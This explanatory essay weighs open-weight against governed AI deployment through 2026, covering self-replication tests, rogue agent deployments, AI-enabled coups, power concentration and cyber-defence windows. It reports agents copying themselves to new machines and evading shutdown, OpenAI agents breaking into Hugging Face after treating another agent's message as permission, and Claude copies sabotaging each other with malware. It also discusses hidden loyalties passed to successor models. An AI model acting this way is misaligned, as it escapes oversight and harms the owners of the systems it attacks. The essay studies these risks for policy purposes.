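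Finally, the agent has to avoid being switched off. The developer of a closed model can cut off an agent that uses its service, wherever the rest of the agent's software is running. With an open-weight model, someone has to find each copy and get the machine's owner to delete it.

A person who releases an agent on purpose makes the early steps much easier by supplying the weights, the first machine and the first month's rent. The agent then only has to keep itself running. Few people would want to do this, but the ChaosGPT experiment suggests that some would try. AISI says the consequences could range from something like a very annoying spam bot to costly cyberattacks, but warns that they might be especially hard to reverse.

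### Tests of self-replication

Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested whether agents could break into another computer and install a working copy of a model there. The open-weight models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model attempting the task | Type | Attempts that produced a working copy |
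|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% |

These figures exclude attempts that the model refused. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine and spread to three others, one after another, across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. No human intervened after the first instruction. The model is small enough to run on a high-end gaming graphics card.

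The test was much easier than the real world. Each target had a planted flaw and no other defences, and the researchers told the agent which computer to attack. Outside the test, an agent would have to find machines that were vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think this search, which they didn't test, is probably the main obstacle.

That obstacle would shrink if a model could run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated this for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the researchers split a small Google model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging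 Face's investigators, spread to all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model to complete every step.

GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a television box. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but couldn't combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

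Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. He is right that the experiment doesn't show that an AI model can spread this way outside a test. But many household devices are badly protected, and computer worms without AI have spread through them for years. An AI worm could also work out how to use devices it had never encountered.

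Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one device would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two months, as long as the worm kept finding new devices and nobody removed it. That is slow for a worm, so defenders might have weeks to respond, but they would have no central service to shut down. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises making systems harder to infect and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

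All these tests measured what a model can do when told to replicate. An accidental escape also requires the model to try without being told. Air and colleagues note that AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet have made such a deployment highly resistant to discovery and shutdown. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and four months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

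### Why the least careful developer matters most

METR could carry out its assessment because it involved only four companies and all of them agreed to it. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Nobody could assess everyone who has downloaded a capable model in this way, and some of those people will be much less careful than the four companies.

Suppose, for illustration, that five careful developers each have a 1% chance per year of permanently losing control of an agent. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Adding a careless developer with a 20% chance raises the total to about 24%. If the five careful developers halve their own risks, the total only falls to 22%. If the careless developer halves its risk instead, the total falls to 14%. One developer's safety work therefore does little to protect everyone else when another developer is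 much more dangerous. GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, which has many developers, includes such losses of control.

The calculation assumes that every developer's agents are equally dangerous. In practice the least careful developers may have weaker models, and the others may use the time to prepare, as they can with hacking. But a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to get away from its operator, as the results for Qwen3.6-27B suggest.

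Competition can also make careful developers less careful. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training to improve security, which it says caused significant cost and delay. A company might accept that delay if it had one cautious rival, but with 20 rivals it has to expect that at least one will keep going, so pausing loses it more of its lead and benefits the world less.

Supporters of open models reply that secrecy is dangerous because it leaves a company to find its own mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. If the weights had been public, any laboratory could have tested the model for the same behaviour without an invitation and looked for ways to train the model to stop.

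This is an advantage, but a smaller one for AI models than for ordinary open-source software. A programmer can read source code and correct the faulty line, whereas researchers mostly find a model's problems by testing it and fix them by retraining it. A careless operator may never install the corrected version, so public inspection probably helps the typical operator more than the least careful one. Companies can also share some of what they learn without releasing a model, as OpenAI did when it published a technical report on the incident.

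### When every agent works as intended

Better training and inspection of individual models wouldn't prevent every failure, because agents that work well alone can cause harm together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, for example if the pricing agents of rival shops learn to keep prices high.

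SecurityWeek describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model came into conflict. Researchers asked each copy to translate a shared program into a different programming language, without telling it about the others. Over four hours, each agent concluded that the others were deliberately blocking its work. The agents disabled one another's accounts, shut down one another's programs and used self-replicating malware. None of the three tasks was harmful, and this conflict could not have occurred with a single agent.

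The Hugging Face break-in was partly a failure of this kind too. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, so they could do more together than any one could alone. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but treated another agent's message to go ahead as permission. Other agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in, but that didn't stop the rest.

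Developers mostly test their models in isolation, which won't reveal problems that arise between agents. Testing every combination isn't practical, since even 1,000 different agents form 499,500 pairs. A company that runs a monitored service can see many of the agents that use its models and change how they all behave. But when people run open-weight agents on their own machines, each operator may see only one side of a conflict.

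The number of different models matters as well as the number of agents. If thousands of companies run the same free model, they share its flaws, and a mistake that would be tolerable in one company could happen in all of them at once. Hammond and colleagues call these correlated failures. More developers could reduce this risk, because their models would be less likely to fail in the same way.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a much worse outcome in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* ("multipolar" means power is divided among many parties). In one story, companies hand over management to AI systems because these are faster and cheaper, and companies that keep people in charge lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in ways people can no longer follow. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as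 drinking water and farmland. Each company's AI systems keep doing what made that company successful, and none of them rebels.

The owners need drinking water too, so an AI system that served them well would warn them. But a warning doesn't help an owner who would go bankrupt by slowing down alone. Governments already stop companies from poisoning rivers for profit, but a legal limit works only if someone can enforce it on every competitor. If ten companies with closed models got into the same race, a government could inspect them and shut off their systems if necessary. It would have no comparable way to enforce a limit on millions of privately run copies.

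## Whether wide access spreads power or concentrates it

A government that can switch off every company's AI systems can also decide who may use them. If AI becomes decisive in war, business and politics, the few people who control access to it will have power over everyone else, and their opponents will have to resist without it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing such a concentration of power, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

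### Who chose the users of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and instead offered it to a small group of large technology companies. Anthropic had warned US officials beforehand, but Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that one company was still effectively deciding who could have some of the most advanced hacking abilities ever developed. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab was struck by how much depended on private actors "who aren't accountable to the public". Some security experts thought the world would be safer if every defender had the model.

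Z.ai made a similar complaint when it announced GLM-5.3 in August, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. But Baptista and Chen report that the company also planned to reserve the model's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, so Z.ai would have to decide who qualified.

Anthropic's control over this level of ability lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 came close to matching it. Five months is little time to abuse a commercial advantage, but it might be enough to seize a government.

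### AI-enabled coups

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. It describes three ways a small group might use AI to take power. Wide access would help against some of these much more than others.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Free model weights would do little to prevent this, because having a capable chatbot wouldn't enable citizens to stop an army of robots. A rule that military systems must refuse illegal orders would help, provided someone could enforce it.

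Someone at an AI company could also give a model a hidden loyalty. If the model then helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might later rely on those successors without knowing whom they served. Publishing the weights would let outsiders look for a hidden loyalty, but they might not find it, since a well-designed one would show itself only in rare circumstances.

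The third danger is that only one group has AI that excels at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Wide access directly remedies this, as long as the published models are about as good as the group's private one. If they trail by several months, the group has an advantage for those months.

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several independent parties. A developer can do this without publishing anything, for example by giving a legislature, the courts and outside auditors the same hosted model that the executive uses. This would prevent exclusive access without giving every criminal access too, but it would work only if the developer couldn't quietly cut off the executive's critics.

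### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to avoid both gatekeepers and disasters. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposed "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without depending on a central authority. His examples include secure software, better indoor air and tools for checking whether a claim is true.

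The idea rests on a theory about politics as well as safety. The theory is that better defences would make dispersed power more stable, because small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy, as the Swiss have done with the help of their mountains. If attack is easy, people need a powerful protector, who may turn on them.

Barnett and Scher's objection that some weapons are much easier to build than to block also applies to this theory. But Buterin doesn't rely entirely on defence. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them again every week.

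That would give the bodies enormous power. Buterin would limit it by making each approval apply to every chip at once, so they couldn't exempt their friends from a halt. This would guard against favouritism, but not against a mistaken or unnecessary halt. Buterin is one of the best-known advocates of decentralisation, yet he would accept such a power if defences fell behind.

### Free models, scarce chips

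Publishing a model spreads some kinds of power but not others. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of democratising the technology: letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing decisions about how to govern it. Freely available weights help most with use and somewhat with development, since outsiders can adapt a model, but they give nobody a share of OpenAI's profits or a vote on what it builds next.

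Computing power remains concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Companies' share was 80%, up from 40% in 2019. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total and is now well over a year old.

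Demand since then has favoured the largest buyers. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much capacity that companies that host other people's models struggle to get chips. Hosts therefore compete little on price, and open-weight models are still far from the cheap commodity their supporters hope for. Lambert expects the closed developers to win as long as this lasts, because they have larger operations and can design their models, data centres and chips to work together.

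Suppose a company has 1,000 times as many chips as a university, and a private model that does twice as much useful work per chip as the best free one. The company can then do 2,000 times as much AI work as the university. Publishing the model would halve that advantage, but the company could still do 1,000 times as much work because it has more chips.

For some purposes the remaining gap doesn't matter. A newspaper that wants to check a ministry's accounts, or a dissident who wants an adviser that no company can cut off, needs one good model and a modest amount of computing time. Freely available model weights protect this kind of independence well. They are less useful for competing with a large company or resisting an army, where it matters how much AI each side can run.

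Data is also unevenly spread. Companies with many customers can learn from how people use their products, and most open-weight developers do not release their training data. James Landay argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that science and society need fully open-source models.

The supply of free models also depends on money from a few sources. In November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was discussing investments in Thinking Machines Lab and Groq, a partnership with Reflection AI, and the purchase of Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If all these deals had gone through, one chip company would have owned the main public repository of open-weight models and had a stake in some of the most prominent American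 companies that make them.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

The best free models come from an even smaller group. The timeline of key open-weight releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists four between February and August 2026, three from Z.ai and one from Moonshot. In November, Lambert called Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, the best Western open-weight model in a while, but still put it far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

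More money might not change this quickly. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, blames a shortage of talent, since most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He thinks Moonshot's staff are probably as skilled as those at the leading American companies but lack compute.

Relying on a Chinese model is in one way safer than relying on an American service. If a hospital in Kenya runs Kimi K3 on its own machines, nobody in China can switch it off. The company behind an American service can switch off the models it provides, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026.

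The hospital depends on getting newer versions. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing weights, existing copies would keep working but would soon fall behind, including in their ability to find security flaws. China could then offer newer models only to friendly countries. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, other countries' dependence on Chinese systems gives China this kind of influence. Another danger is that a model could have a hidden loyalty, which a foreign government might have more reason to try to build in than a start-up would.

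Wide access to Chinese models therefore reduces the power of American companies more reliably than that of large states. A country that wanted to depend on neither would need several suppliers, or enough compute and skilled people to keep improving a downloaded model itself.

### Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued publicly over these questions in the second half of 2026. Huang wanted the United States to produce more open-weight models, while Amodei wanted more caution about the most capable ones.

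Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute over open-weight models to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. In July, reports said the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. Four days later, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang promoted an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure, because a flaw or break-in at one provider can affect everybody. They accepted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

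In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that they widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. But he disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and biology was where he most feared the opposite. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

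Amodei's greatest fear was also about concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian governments. He pointed out that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security ministry. Freely available model weights would be irrelevant to that danger. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on large-scale distillation of American models.

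Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from each new model that people want to run. Lambert adds that Nvidia benefits from having many customers, because a few very large ones could develop their own chips and reduce its profits. A senior figure at an AI company told the Financial Times that Huang wanted models to become interchangeable so that Nvidia would keep the best position in the industry. On that view, freely available model weights would shift power from AI developers to Nvidia.

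Anthropic sells access to closed models and is preparing to go public. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that plentiful free models could reduce its profit margins. Limits on distillation would protect its lead, and limits on chip sales would slow its Chinese competitors, though Nvidia would lose customers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei denies wanting protection and says that a ban on American firms using Chinese models would not stop criminals.

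The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. But self-interest is an imperfect guide to what companies do. OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, yet both signed the letter within days. They gave up little by signing, since the letter committed neither company to publishing its best model.

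The two chief executives met at a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei replied that it was important to be honest, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Huang had said that month that he wanted no new AI laws.

On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned. Investors and AI executives told the Financial Times that open-weight developers had lost their most important American backer, and one of them expected more of the world's compute to end up with the leading AI companies and large cloud providers. If they are right about his importance, the American supply of free models depended heavily on one person, which made it a poor basis for spreading power.

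### How proliferation could end in surveillance

Wide access might also concentrate power if it leads to attacks. After a serious attack, frightened voters want protection, and only large institutions can watch everyone who might carry out the next one. Governments then take emergency powers, which they may keep.

The United States offers a mild example. Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect the phone records of most Americans. In 2014 an official watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, found no case in which this programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. A democracy can therefore reverse such measures, but this reversal took more than a decade despite weak evidence that the programme worked.

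Bostrom argued that constant surveillance would be needed if almost anyone could make weapons of mass destruction, and he has described how it might work. In his "high-tech panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers if someone seems to be making such a weapon. Bostrom doesn't recommend building this now, and he warns that it could make tyranny easier.

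Errors would be one problem. Suppose one in a million of the world's eight billion people, or 8,000 in all, are planning mass murder. A system that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 7,920 plotters and about eight million innocent people. Investigators would have to look into about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Further checks could clear most of the innocent people, but investigators would need the power to search millions of homes.

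Another problem is who would run the surveillance system. Past secret police needed many informers and clerks, some of whom leaked information or refused orders. If AI does the watching, a ruler needs far fewer people, which is the danger Davidson and colleagues describe. The system would also have to work in every country, because an attacker could move to one that had opted out. A world authority strong enough to keep every country in the system would be hard to remove.

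Lambert, who supports open models, expects a milder version of this sequence. He wrote in November that no popular Chinese open-weight model had yet driven a major hack, but that this was a matter of "when, not if". He fears that hasty laws would follow and concentrate power in a way that would be very hard to undo. If he is right, supporters of wide access have their own reason to care about misuse, because one bad attack could lead to laws that restrict that access.

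Pavel and colleagues reach the opposite result in The Wild Frontier, where governments exhaust themselves and lose power to other groups. The likelier outcome probably depends on how bad the attacks are and whether the state can still function. Frequent fraud and hacking might slowly weaken a government, while a single attack that killed 100,000 people would be more likely to strengthen it.

### Resilience or restriction

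In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should prepare for misuse instead of trying to keep AI from spreading. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. This would leave time to build defences.

They also doubt that an AI model is the right place to stop an attack. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email service can detect that the same message went to 10,000 strangers with a link to a fake bank. Such defences work whichever model the attacker used, including one the defenders didn't know existed.

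In their view, restriction makes society brittle. If only a few companies may offer capable models, many organisations will share the same weaknesses, and people may neglect other defences because they trust the restriction to hold. Enforcement also becomes more intrusive as training gets cheaper. A regulator can inspect a few dozen large data centres without troubling most citizens, but if training costs fall sixfold a year, it will eventually have to watch universities, medium-sized firms and perhaps private homes, so restriction could also lead to mass surveillance.

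Secrecy can also fail suddenly. Nolan recalls that in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to be made by the US National Security Agency. Attackers later used some of the code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history. The agency had restricted access to the tools, and the victims of the attacks had little warning when that restriction failed.

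*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, favours restriction because some attackers can't be deterred and some defences are too slow. For example, power stations and waterworks may run software with known flaws for months or years. In biology, attackers have the advantage, in the paper's view. It proposes tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft and keeping models with catastrophic abilities off the open market.

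"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that deterrence can keep AI from concentrating power in one country. If a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should stop it from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But the threat of foreign sabotage offers little protection to citizens whose own government uses AI against them, so it leaves much of the problem of coups unsolved.

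The case for resilience is strongest for harms that a society can survive and learn from, such as fraud and most hacking, and weakest for a contagious virus, where one failure could kill millions of people before anyone improved the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of gradual change is also less reassuring than it was, because attackers can adopt a new model much faster than a hospital can replace its equipment.

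Restrictions also differ in how much power they concentrate. Denying the public expert help with dangerous viruses takes almost no political power from citizens and gives no company the means to rule them. But if the public can't use the best general-purpose models at all, the companies and officials who can will have an advantage in nearly everything. A company that hosts a model can block help with dangerous viruses and leave the rest of the model available. This is much harder once the weights are published, because the same file contains the model's abilities in virology, programming and legal advice.

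## How a world with governed deployment would differ

Under governed deployment, a company can offer most of a model's abilities to the public and keep the dangerous ones for people it has checked. No country has a complete system of this kind, but Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how one could work. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it began adding about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. A week later it released a newer model in two versions: Fable 5, which was available to the public and had strong filters against hacking, and Mythos 5, which had fewer filters and was available only to trusted partners.

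By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. In December 2026, companies therefore control access only to the newest abilities, and anyone can use those that are a few months older.

### Which controls survive the publication of weights

A company has to know who its customers are before it can give them different levels of access, so tiered access starts with identity checks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme that lets verified security professionals work without some of the filters that apply to other customers. In September, OpenAI was also preparing to release its Astra model broadly while limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Identity checks keep anonymous strangers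 from getting expert help with an attack, but they don't stop someone who has stolen a verified customer's key, so the company also has to monitor how customers use its models.

Much of this monitoring is automatic. Small AI systems called classifiers read requests and answers, and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter then usually unlocks only one of those harmless tasks. If a customer keeps trying, the company can ban the account. Attackers can return under another name, but each attempt takes time and leaves evidence.

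These controls all depend on keeping the weights secure, because a thief could run a stolen copy without them. Staged release gives defenders a model first, so that they can repair flaws before attackers can look for them. Incident reporting helps keep one company's failure from recurring at another. After OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, other developers knew what behaviour to look for in their own agents.

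Legal liability gives developers a reason to be careful about what they release, because they may have to pay for the harm it causes. Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a company worth $2 billion has an expected loss of only $20 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it.

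Once somebody publishes equally capable weights, some of these controls lose nearly all their force and others keep part of it.

| Control | Harm it can stop | Once equally capable weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and tiers | Strangers getting expert help with attacks | Attackers can download a model instead |
| Monitoring and account bans | Repeated misuse by the same customer | Still catch attackers who stay on the service |
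| Staged release | Attacks on flaws that defenders haven't had time to find | Gains no more time, but repairs already made still count |
| Security of weights | Theft of a model the developer meant to keep | Still protects more capable models |
| Incident reporting | The same failure at several companies | Victims can still report, but often can't tell which model was involved |
| Legal liability | Careless releases | Still deters developers that a court can reach and that can afford to pay |

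Monitoring is still somewhat useful even for abilities that have already spread, because some criminals still steal access to closed models. But the most careful attackers are the most likely to switch to unmonitored models.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

A restriction that lasts only a few months may still be worth having if defenders use the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for relying on this adaptation buffer. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent such AI from spreading.

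Toner's argument depends on the difference between building the best model and reaching a fixed level of capability. Building the best model gets more expensive every year, so a government can keep track of the few companies that try. But a terrorist only needs a model good enough for the attack, and the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

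The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. Call the first date *K* and the second *W*. A defence that takes time *R* to put in place will be ready only if

*R* ≤ *W* − *K*.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Limited restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, delay *W*, and better forecasts and tests bring *K* forward. A month's earlier warning adds as much time as a month's delay, without denying anyone a model. Earlier warning is less useful, though, when defenders need the model itself. A hospital can buy masks based on a forecast, but a software company can't use one to find the flaws in its code.

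Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several new threats might arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse, because societies have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

### The 143 days after Mythos Preview

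The hacking abilities of Mythos Preview offer a chance to measure a real buffer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found by its partners | 45 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights | 129 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | About 143 |

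Defenders had a head start of about 143 days. Z.ai's delay accounted for 14 of those days, and the rest came from Anthropic's technical lead and its decision not to sell the model to everyone. If Anthropic had published the weights on 7 April, defenders would have had almost no head start.

A single flaw can be repaired, and the repair installed, well within 143 days. Developers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By convention, whoever found the flaw then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. Together these steps take about 59 days, so both could have been completed for a flaw reported by 30 June before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

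The difficulty was the number of flaws. Besides its partners' work, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. People had to check each one. By 22 May they had assessed 1,752, of which 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Even if all that checking took place after 7 April, the pace was only 39 a day, and at that rate the remaining 4,450 would have taken until mid-September. Anthropic could have hired more checkers, but repairs were slow too. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

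That 14% repair rate was measured early in the process and leaves out some unannounced repairs, so the share had probably risen a good deal by August. Companies that repaired their own code also moved faster. Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Companies with their own engineers therefore gained much more from the same 143 days than volunteer-run projects did.

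The head start did let developers repair flaws in widely used software. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The newer model also found a flaw, since repaired, in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. That flaw would have let an attacker build a convincing copy of a bank's website.

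It didn't make software safe, however. GLM-5.3 still helped Epoch AI break six later versions of Firefox, and nobody used the spring and summer to repair the PHP flaw that an audit had found in 2024. There is good evidence that defenders fixed thousands of flaws, but only weak evidence of how much safer the public became, because nobody can count the attacks that the repairs prevented.

In late August, AI and security companies signed an open letter calling for faster action. "If we act decisively, we can use the defenders' window", they wrote, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). That window was closing the same week for abilities at the level of Mythos Preview.

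The two weeks Z.ai spent evaluating the model with vetted security partners were long enough to fix an average flaw, but not for most users to install the fix. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that this measure was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for as long as they offer their most capable hacking models. Z.ai can't go back to such a system. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, records 410,074 downloads in one month and links to 40 altered versions, most of them compressed to run on less hardware. One user may account for many downloads, but even a few thousand private copies would be too many to recall.

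### The cryptography that no one can replace in a few months

Some defences take years to put in place. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

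Anthropic doesn't keep all such work secret. In July, it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, because neither threatened any system in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the December findings do concern systems in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

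The remedy is to move to "post-quantum" cryptography, using standards that governments adopted to resist future quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics, which does not have the newly found weaknesses. In a 2026 press release, the US National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the move. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

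Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027. Google's target is 2029, and the US federal government's is 2030, brought forward from 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Open-weight models currently trail released closed ones by about three to seven months. If the same lag applied here, counting from the announcement, attackers could have a comparable model between March and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI might just be ready by then, but the federal government would still be years from finishing.

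That estimate is crude. The lag is longer because the models that found the weaknesses are unreleased, but some of it had already passed by the time of the announcement. Finding the weaknesses may take a lot of compute and expert guidance as well as a good model. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit them.

Even so, secrecy may not last long. Two companies made discoveries of this kind separately within months, so a third could too, and every rival knows from the announcement that there is something to find. Without the announcement, though, network operators would have had less reason to hurry.

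Withholding the methods can't fully protect old messages either. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. A ministry that changes its cryptography in 2029 protects what it sends from then on, but a rival that copied its messages in 2026 can still decrypt those messages later. Some equipment will also stay exposed until its owners replace it, because they can't update the cryptography built into the hardware.

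Progress has been faster where updates are automatic. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum protection. But two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research that slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards, though it found no practical way to break them. Organisations may have to change their cryptography again, so systems that make such changes easy are a better investment than a single replacement.

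If the first models able to find these weaknesses had been open-weight, anyone might have discovered them, including someone who preferred to sell the attack. Governed deployment gave defenders a warning, but it is too early to tell whether they will act on it in time.

### The June order against Anthropic

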